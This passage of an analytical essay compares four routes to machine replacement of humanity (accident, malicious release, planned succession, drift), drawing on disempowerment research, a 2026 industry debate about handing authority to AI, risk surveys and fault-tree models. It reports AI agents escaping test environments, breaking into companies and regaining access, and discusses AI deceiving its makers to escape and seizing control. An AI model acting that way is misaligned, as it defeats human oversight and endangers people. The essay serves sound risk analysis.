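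People might not feel any poorer while this happened. Suppose human consumption starts at 70 per cent of the economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the whole economy grows by 30 per cent. After ten years people would consume about a third more, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 7 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". The disempowerment becomes absolute if machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, much as Moravec predicted for a completely free market, or if companies stop supplying what people need to survive. Wages are an unreliable warning because they could rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, as they do in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

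The argument about culture, which here includes beliefs and habits as well as art, is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that badly harmed those people tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, dwindled from several thousand people to a handful. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas themselves, and an idea that spread mainly among AI systems could do people far more harm without dying out.

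Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Afterwards, a few lines of instructions could bring out similar behaviour even in other companies' models. So AI systems can preserve a pattern nobody designed, although it was mostly people who spread this one, because they found Sydney fascinating.

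Human culture could also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but have little influence in the countries around them.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolution. The closest test case is the "rentier state", a country that lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect, and automated police and armies would remove the chance that somebody refuses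 an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can harm one another as easily as they can correct one another. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, as Moravec proposed, it prevents poverty but makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

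### Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which this process ends in human extinction. Many people in the story accept the deaths as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress, though nobody aims to kill humans.

In the story, language models take over business correspondence in 2026. Customers grow to prefer them and get upset if a human answers. Humanoid robots spread from 2027, first as a convenience and then as something middle-class professionals need to keep up with their work. The robots listen patiently and keep secrets, so many owners begin to see them as friends. By 2028 or 2029 people are debating whether robots are slaves, and the robots join in, because many owners and developers have trained or asked them to argue for their own rights. More and more courts and parliaments grant those rights.

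Politics changes in a similar way. AI systems can't run for office at first, so they advise human politicians, who come close to promising to approve whatever the AI recommends. The economy improves, and people in many places benefit. Some countries then let AI systems stand for election. In 2030 unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. The robots soon do most of the work and buying, and outnumber human voters.

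By the time farmland is worth more under solar panels than under crops, people have neither the money nor the votes to save it. Some protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the rest starve or die from other effects of the machine economy, such as pollution that doesn't harm machines.

The story's dates are far too early. Even if factories were making about ten million humanoids a year by 2030, the upper end of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, robots could not outnumber human voters that year. The killing of the protesters is also hard to reconcile with an omnicide that is supposed to be unintentional, since Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it grows out of an intentional killing. They can answer that most of the deaths come from hunger rather than the fighting.

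Several steps toward replacement would require public decisions. Legislators would have to let robots own property and vote while humans were still the majority, and voters could object. But even if robots never got the vote, people could gradually lose most of their influence if companies owned the robots and politicians followed AI advice.

### Delegation in 2026

AI companies have delegated more of their own work to AI than most companies have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic reported both figures itself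 and used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

Leading research is much closer to taking control than writing code to a person's instructions, so the smaller number matters more here. Outside evidence suggests people still contribute a lot of the judgement. In a July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

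Other companies are moving more slowly. AI use among American firms rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both wrote about in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent. That weakens the claim that competition leaves companies no choice, because a firm that gains nothing from AI puts little pressure on its rivals, though they may still feel pressure from fear of falling behind.

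Governments have also begun to delegate to AI, though nobody has a good measure of how much. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption, though he remained formally responsible for it. The appointment was partly a publicity stunt, but Rama justified it the way Kaczynski predicted, by claiming that a machine would make better decisions.

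### The handover debate of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball opposes this consensus and says people share it because they think replacement is inevitable, rather than because they think it is good.

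He published a version of the lecture in November as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own. He describes a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money better than people can. If human managers only slow the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". He warns that people could make wise decisions at every step and still reach an outcome they dislike. His argument is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the economy, and he works at a company building the technology.

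A week earlier, in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) had described the same resignation in San Francisco. A man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories told her casually that he expected an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought nobody could now stop it from being built. His greatest fear was that everyone might die. Teslo reports that many people she met considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. She calls this view "handoverism" and distinguishes it from the rarer wish for humanity to disappear. Her evidence is a few weeks of conversations after moving to the city, and she points out that people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects.

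Alexandr Wang of Meta added his statement on 22 November. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* describes it as an implicit response to an Anthropic mathematician's still unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Wang rejected a "handover" and wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe, TheWrap reports. He thought a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

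Stuart Russell told NDTV that people could lose control slowly or quickly. The slow version is a drift that he thinks has already begun. An office worker teaches an AI to do her job, and the same thing happens at every level until the company dismisses its people and AI runs it. Governments and universities follow. Because people do less of the thinking, their abilities weaken and they depend on AI even more. The fast version would be an accident in which machines decide that humans are a threat and destroy them.

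On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that it would likewise be irrational to refuse a superintelligence that prevents disasters better than any person. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often called publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

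Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The blogger thezvi quotes the reply at length in *Being Against Handoverism*. In it, Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have always promised faster and better decisions. He says people should not give up self-determination even if the promise is true. He separates government by AI from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software by itself, which he often favours. He also wants limits on how independently AI builds its successors, and thinks society may need to slow some uses that would eliminate many jobs.

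The reports about Anthropic's staff are weak evidence of company policy, because the sources are anonymous and the article presents them alongside criticism from competitors. thezvi finds Amodei's answer consistent with his other public statements. But Mills also quotes Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives depend on the decision.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear when AI systems do only a few tasks. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. If AI systems also plan the roads, write the budget and advise the minister who approves it, the passenger has much less to choose, although each system is only doing a task. People who worry about drift doubt that anyone would notice when the tasks together amounted to governing.

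### When acceptance becomes a choice

People can foresee replacement without choosing it, and criminal law draws a similar distinction between knowledge and purpose. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would stop the process if they could do so without giving up too much. The man Teslo met presumably would, since he doesn't prefer the outcome. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Teslo also said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves.

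The essayist Scott Alexander comes closer to deliberately choosing to hand over control. Teslo quotes him saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". His position doesn't depend on moral arguments for replacing humans with better beings, because he expects people to benefit. But if governments acted on it, they would be carrying out a planned succession, even if everybody lived comfortably afterwards.

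Inevitability is a weaker excuse for a group than for any one of its members. An engineer who resigns will probably change nothing, and a company that stops alone may only help its rivals. But if the leading companies and governments could stop together, they can't truthfully claim that stopping was impossible, only that they failed to agree. If they had a realistic chance of agreement and rejected it for profit or military advantage, the result would still be drift, but they would bear much of the blame.

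Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that building machines to replace human workers is already the decisive choice. A democratic process would begin by asking whether to build them at all, and nobody has held that vote. This is a good objection to companies that consult the public only about details. It does not show that the companies want humanity to lose control, but people can be responsible for harm they did not want, as drunk drivers are.

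Refusing also becomes harder over time, as the staff who could take the work back retire and nobody trains replacements. People who decide early can therefore refuse most easily, but they have the least evidence that they should.

### Whether owners, voters and the law could keep control

The simplest reason to doubt drift is that people would own the machines and could use their property rights to give orders and collect the profits. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, because owning the old sources of wealth was not enough when new ones grew so fast. The example shows that owners can fall behind, but these owners lost power to other people. Machines would have to gain control of property some other way, perhaps because owners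 who left every decision to AI did better than those who interfered. Even if shareholders kept control, most people would lose influence because they own few shares.

Voters have a stronger claim, because a citizen's vote counts whether or not she has a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. Norway has drawn great wealth from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, unlike many rentier states. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that citizens can keep control of a rich state if they already control it when the money arrives. However, Norway still needs people to staff its offices, police and army, and no country has yet shown that democracy can last when the state doesn't need its citizens for anything.

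Laws could reserve some powers for humans. Besides restrictions and taxes like those in Moravec's plan, Kulveit and colleagues suggest subsidising human participation in important industries. They also want governments to measure the problem, such as by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how hard new laws are for people to understand. They expect the restrictions to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more by getting around rules that cost them more, and countries that keep people in charge might fall behind countries that don't.

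A rule that requires a human signature is also easy to satisfy with someone who signs everything. Another difficulty, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), is that gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event, so much of the work of managing it would have to come after AI is in use. But societies sometimes keep slow, expensive human institutions. Many countries still use juries, for instance, though a panel of professionals would be quicker. Competition has not forced them to stop, perhaps because slow courts don't make a country lose wars or export markets.

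Drift toward replacement might also provoke reactions that interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, riots or a change of government, any of which could delay the next generation of AI. A slow decline that left most people comfortable would be less likely to provoke such reactions.

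### Whether aligned AI could defend people

If researchers solved misalignment and every AI system did what its user wanted, people could ask their systems to warn them about drift, explain complicated laws and negotiate with other people's systems. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their own proposals, because delegates could keep up with an economy that moves too fast for people. This possibility is a serious objection to the idea that less human work must mean less human influence. A wealthy person who employs good lawyers and accountants has more power than she would if she did everything herself.

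Kulveit and colleagues reply that an obedient system serves whoever gives it orders. A company's AI would help the company replace its workers, and a government's AI would help the government win arguments with its citizens. A worker's AI might predict the outcome, but it could not prevent it unless enough other people sided with her. They therefore think that researchers would have to learn how to align a whole society of interacting people and machines, as well as individual systems. They admit that nobody has a concrete plan for this.

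AI could still make agreement easier, since AI delegates could search for a compromise among millions of people much faster than diplomats can. But people would have to trust the delegates, whose advice would be hardest to check on the complicated questions for which people needed it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that aligned systems could monitor the others and stay ahead of them while humans remained in charge. thezvi reports that Barak does not expect this to succeed on the current path, and that Barak wants to cap the rate of progress but doesn't know how. thezvi concludes that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

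## How likely each route is, and how the routes combine

Researchers have often estimated the total danger from AI, but they have much less often broken it down by cause. No major survey seems to have asked separately about accident, malicious release, planned succession and drift, so any ranking of the four has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Estimates of the total risk

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. One question is how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

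*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), by the psychologist Julian Kauk, gives the spread of answers from the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. The median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

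AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies. The median estimate had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, about a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The survey also predates the break-ins of 2026.

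The question differs slightly from asking about replacement. A plague that killed everyone would count even if no machines survived it. But a researcher who expected people to live pleasantly under machine rule might leave that outcome out because it didn't seem "severe".

Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked about the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they gave a "1 in X" chance.

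In the institute's forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent (cited in Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kauk notes that estimates from experts in the subject and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, differed by a factor of about ten. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr. A peaceful handover to machines would not count, because the question is about deaths.

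Estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them presumably chose their careers because they already considered the risk high. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. However, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

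### Estimates by cause

In August 2020 an online survey asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to divide the risk by cause, and 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and then say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the explanation:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
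- Developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and people lose control once the systems are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure rather than the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. The researchers disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Almost two-thirds of them gave at least three of the options no more than 10 per cent each, yet at least one researcher gave each option 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

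Hostile and influence-seeking systems belong to the accident route, and misuse includes malicious release. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals falls between accident and drift, because the systems are misaligned but people lose influence gradually. The median researcher gave a total of 50 per cent to the three scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals. The survey is six years old and predates anything like the agents of 2026.

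Saeri and colleagues ran a larger exercise in late 2025 with 272 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. The table shows five of the results. "Practical precautions" means that governments and organisations make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

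| Risk | No additional precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The figure for weapons and cyberattacks is about deliberate use, while the one for misalignment is closer to the accident route. But the rows can't be added together or used to rank the routes, because the ranges of uncertainty are wide (15 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks) and the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, covers harm by malicious people, by misaligned systems and by systems that fail.

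The study also counts events far smaller than the replacement of humans as catastrophes. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Forecasters in those tournaments put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

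In November 2026 Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and asked them which of four causes was most likely. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88 per cent of their answers, competitive pressure for 10 per cent, failures within organisations for 1 per cent, and malicious use for almost none. Their estimates of the total risk clustered around 10 per cent and varied much less than the researchers' estimates.

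Kauk doesn't consider these answers independent judgments. The models learned from human writing, probably including reports of expert surveys, and their developers shaped how they respond. The list also doesn't match the four routes well. Its "competitive pressure" category covers both automated wars that escalate out of control, which would be accidents, and growing dependence on AI, which would be drift.

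Researchers seem to worry about the causes in a different order. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey around 70 per cent felt substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and most saw the major risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society as it spreads, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. However, concern is different from probability, since a researcher may worry more about engineered viruses because they could kill people soon, while thinking that a misaligned AI is more likely to end human control.

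Planned succession is missing from the 2020 scenarios, the 24 risks in the Delphi study and Kauk's list of causes. Experts may consider it too unlikely to ask about, or they may not have thought of it as a separate cause.

### What the literature discusses

Another possible source of evidence is how often researchers write about each cause. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and classifications. It classed 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. For the remaining 30 per cent, the sources left the intention unclear.

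This even split does not mean that accidents and deliberate acts are equally likely to lead to replacement. The collection covers risks from plagiarism to pandemics and counts each one an author names, so five kinds of fraud add five intentional risks while human extinction adds only one. Slattery and colleagues also call a risk intentional if it is an expected result of a person or an AI system pursuing a goal. An AI deceiving its makers to escape could therefore count as intentional, even though it would be an accident from the makers' point of view.

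Writers may also overlook a danger until it happens. Only 7 per cent of the classifications mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting, but about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their collection does not measure how likely or severe the risks are.

### Fault trees

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare disaster by breaking the disaster into smaller events. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies one such method, the fault tree, to AI. Analysts have long used fault trees to study nuclear power stations. The disaster is at the top of the tree, and the events that could cause it branch out below. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, while an OR gate joins events when any one of them would be enough.

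Barrett and Baum's tree has six main conditions, all of which must hold for an AI to cause a catastrophe. An AI gains control if superintelligence is possible, people build an AI that can repeatedly improve itself, and their attempts to contain it fail. It then uses that control to cause a catastrophe if people fail to give it safe goals, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

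To find the chance that two events both happen, multiply the chance of the first by the chance of the second given that the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For an OR gate, the chance that at least one of two independent events, A and B, happens is 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought many would be highly uncertain, so the numbers below are invented. If each of the six conditions has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is about 12 per cent, and at 90 per cent, about 53 per cent. Raising every estimate from 50 to 70 per cent therefore makes the calculated chance of disaster more than seven times as high.

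The definition of disaster matters just as much. Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the idea, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny would not in itself be a catastrophe. If that loss does count as a disaster, only the three conditions for gaining control have to be met. At 50 per cent each, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent, eight times the chance of all six.

The same method can turn each route to replacement into a chain.

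| Route | Events that must all happen |
|---|---|
| Accident | A system has a fault or a misjudged goal, acts out of bounds, persists after people discover it, and grows; recovery then fails |
| Malicious release | Somebody wants to do great harm, obtains a capable system and sets it loose; defences then fail |
| Planned succession | Powerful people favour succession and win control of a major state; other states join them or fail to stop them; nobody reverses the handover |
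| Drift | AI does most work more cheaply than people; owners and officials leave decisions to it; people lose their influence; attempts to regain it fail |

Every chain must also include a self-sustaining machine economy.

Suppose that the machine economy already exists and that the four events needed for planned succession have chances of 10, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that the powerful people came to favour succession because a very persuasive AI convinced them. The same AI would probably be advising leaders elsewhere too, so the chance of winning control of a state might rise to 50 per cent and the chance of other states going along to 60 per cent. The product would then be 1.5 per cent, fifteen times as high, even though the chance of the first event had not changed.

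### Why the results are fragile

The easiest mistake is to multiply the chances of each step as if the steps were independent. If each of the four steps after an initial fault had a one in ten chance of happening, one fault in 10,000 would lead to a loss of control. But a system that defeats one defence is probably better than average at defeating the next. If the chances rose from 10 per cent at the first step to 30, 50 and 70 per cent at the next three, about one fault in 95 would lead to a loss of control.

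Analysts may also not know how the events combine. Barrett and Baum labelled two gates of their tree "AND/OR?" for this reason. One of these gates joins four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself, such as safe goals, goals that stay the same, and openness to correction. Trouble might require all four to fail, or a single failure might be enough. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance of trouble is under 1 per cent in the first case and 76 per cent in the second.

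The number of steps in a chain is partly the analyst's choice. Five steps at 80 per cent each give a combined chance of 33 per cent, while splitting the same story into ten steps at 80 per cent each gives 11 per cent. Each smaller step should be more likely, but people rarely feel sure enough about a speculative event to write 90 or 95 per cent. Long chains can therefore make a danger look smaller than it is. Overlooking a whole path to the disaster has the same effect, and Barrett and Baum added several "other" branches to allow for it.

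Engineers can measure how reliable a power station's pumps and valves are because those parts fail often enough. AI researchers now have some comparable data on the early steps of an accident. Anthropic, for example, found that its model broke into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. But those tests had special instructions and connections, so the rate may not apply to ordinary use. Nobody has observed an escaped AI building up its own resources, so no similar data exist for that.

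Drift is the hardest route to model with a fault tree. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes linear risks, which traditional methods can handle, from nonlinear ones with feedback loops and cascading effects. People who delegate work lose the skills to take it back and so delegate more, and a simple fault tree can't represent that loop. It also poorly represents causes that are a matter of degree, such as an election gradually becoming less important without ever being cancelled.

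Fault trees are still useful for comparing defences, even if the final probability means little. Accident and malicious release both depend on weak security around powerful models, so better security would make both less likely. But it would not stop a company's directors from following every recommendation of a perfectly secure AI.

### How the routes mix

Governments that race to build powerful AI could cause an accident. For example, a government might pay a company to finish a military system before a rival country does. If the company skips several months of tests to save time, the system could get out of control. That would be an accident, but it would not have happened without the government's money and hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model describes this combination of accident and government help.

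A malicious release can also depend on a state. Suppose an intelligence agency trains a powerful hacking system and keeps it secret, and an embittered contractor copies it, removes its restrictions and sets it loose. The state paid for the system but wanted to keep it under control. Something like this happened with ordinary software in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, somebody used one of the tools in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

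One branch of Barrett and Baum's tree, "adversary failure", covers an AI whose goals become unsafe because of tampering by a rogue member of its development team, a rival team, a misguided governing body or another AI. A tree for a runaway AI can therefore include malice as one cause among many.

Drift could make every other route easier to complete. A company can recover from an escaped AI if its staff can run essential systems by hand, but after twenty years of automation they may no longer know how. A government that wanted succession would have less to do if machines already ran most offices and factories. It could stop protecting the remaining human jobs, and outsiders might struggle to tell this policy from neglect.

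An accident could also speed up drift. After a fast attack by AI agents, officials might let defensive systems respond without human approval, because people react too slowly. That would be reasonable for blocking a stolen password. But if each new attack led officials to delegate a little more, people could lose control of their defences.

These influences can also reduce the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their agents' break-ins, and governments began asking laboratories to report incidents. A small accident may therefore prevent a larger one if the pauses lead to better safeguards.

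Timing also matters, because a fast route can interrupt a slow one. If drift would take 40 years and there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a fatal accident, drift would have at most a 67 per cent chance of finishing first (0.99⁴⁰). Estimating each route separately and adding the results would therefore count some futures twice.

### One hundred invented futures

An invented example shows why people can agree on the facts and still name different causes. It has 100 futures in which machines replace humanity. An accident in a race that states support causes 40 of them, and other accidents cause 10. Attackers release state-backed systems in 15 and other systems in 5. Another 10 are planned successions, and the remaining 20 are cases of drift.

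| Nearest cause | Needed state support | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Malicious release | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Planned succession | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drift | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **65** | **35** | **100** |

Accidents were the immediate cause in half of the 100 futures, and government help was necessary in 65, with some futures in both groups. Only 10 of those 65, about 15 per cent, were planned, so the need for government help does not show that governments usually want machines to replace people. In 70 of the 100 futures, nobody meant to do great harm or to put machines in humanity's place.

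The example's division by state support depends on the debatable assumption that companies and their customers can bring about drift by themselves. If governments also had to change the law, for example by letting AI systems own property, the number of futures that needed state support would rise from 65 to 85. The number of planned successions would stay at 10, as long as the legislators were only trying to help business.

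The example can also help compare policies. A treaty that ended the race between states could prevent up to 40 replacements by accident. If private companies then caused 15 similar accidents a few years later, the treaty would have prevented 25. A law against planned succession could prevent at most 10, although it might still be worth having if it were cheap and easy to enforce.

The example doesn't show how likely replacement is, because it covers only futures in which replacement happens. If the total chance of replacement were 2 per cent, the chance of replacement by accident would be 1 per cent, and if the total were 20 per cent, the chance by accident would be 10 per cent.

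### Comparing the routes

We have no reliable probabilities for the routes, but we can compare them by how much of each has already happened. For malicious release, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed that people have tried to use their models to develop biological weapons. The entries on warning time and reversibility are judgements based on how each route would work, because none has been completed.

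| | Accident | Malicious release | Planned succession | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps already observed | Agents left test environments, broke into other companies and regained access after a repair | Attackers used agents for theft and spying; some people sought help with biological weapons | Some researchers and technology leaders argue for it | Companies delegate coding and some research; officials consult AI |
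| Steps still missing | Independent growth and a failed recovery | An attack that ends human control | A government that adopts the aim, and rivals that accept it | Owners and voters losing control and failing to regain it |
| Actors needed | One careless developer or operator | One person or small group with a capable system | Leaders of major states, with help from officials and armies | Many companies, officials and customers, without a common plan |
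| Warning time | Possibly weeks of small signs, then hours or days | Possibly none before the release | Probably years, because laws and military orders would have to change | Years or decades, but without a clear alarm |
| Reversibility | Good at first, poor once the system has spread | Poor for the release itself, since nobody can recall copied software; better for most of the damage | Good until machines command the armed forces | Good at first, then worse as people lose skills and influence |

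All four routes also need a self-sustaining machine economy, which does not exist. Its absence does not help rank them, although such an economy would develop during drift.

Planned succession looks the least likely of the four. It needs cooperation from people who would lose power, and no government has adopted it as an aim. Malicious release needs far fewer people, but very few people want machines to replace humans, and those who do must wait for machines able to take over. Accident and drift don't require anyone to want this. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build capable agents and give them more work, and the early steps of both routes are already common.

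That gives accident and drift an advantage over the other two, but it doesn't settle whether accident or drift is more likely. The missing steps could be much harder than the ones people have seen. An escaped AI might never spread beyond the first few rented computers, and voters might stop drift as soon as it threatened their incomes. The answer also depends on how quickly AI improves, because sudden progress would give people less time to catch a dangerous fault, while slow progress would give habits, laws and companies more years to change to suit the machines.

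Drift may happen without a clear warning, so people would have to decide in advance which powers they will not hand over, and regularly check whether they could still take back the rest.
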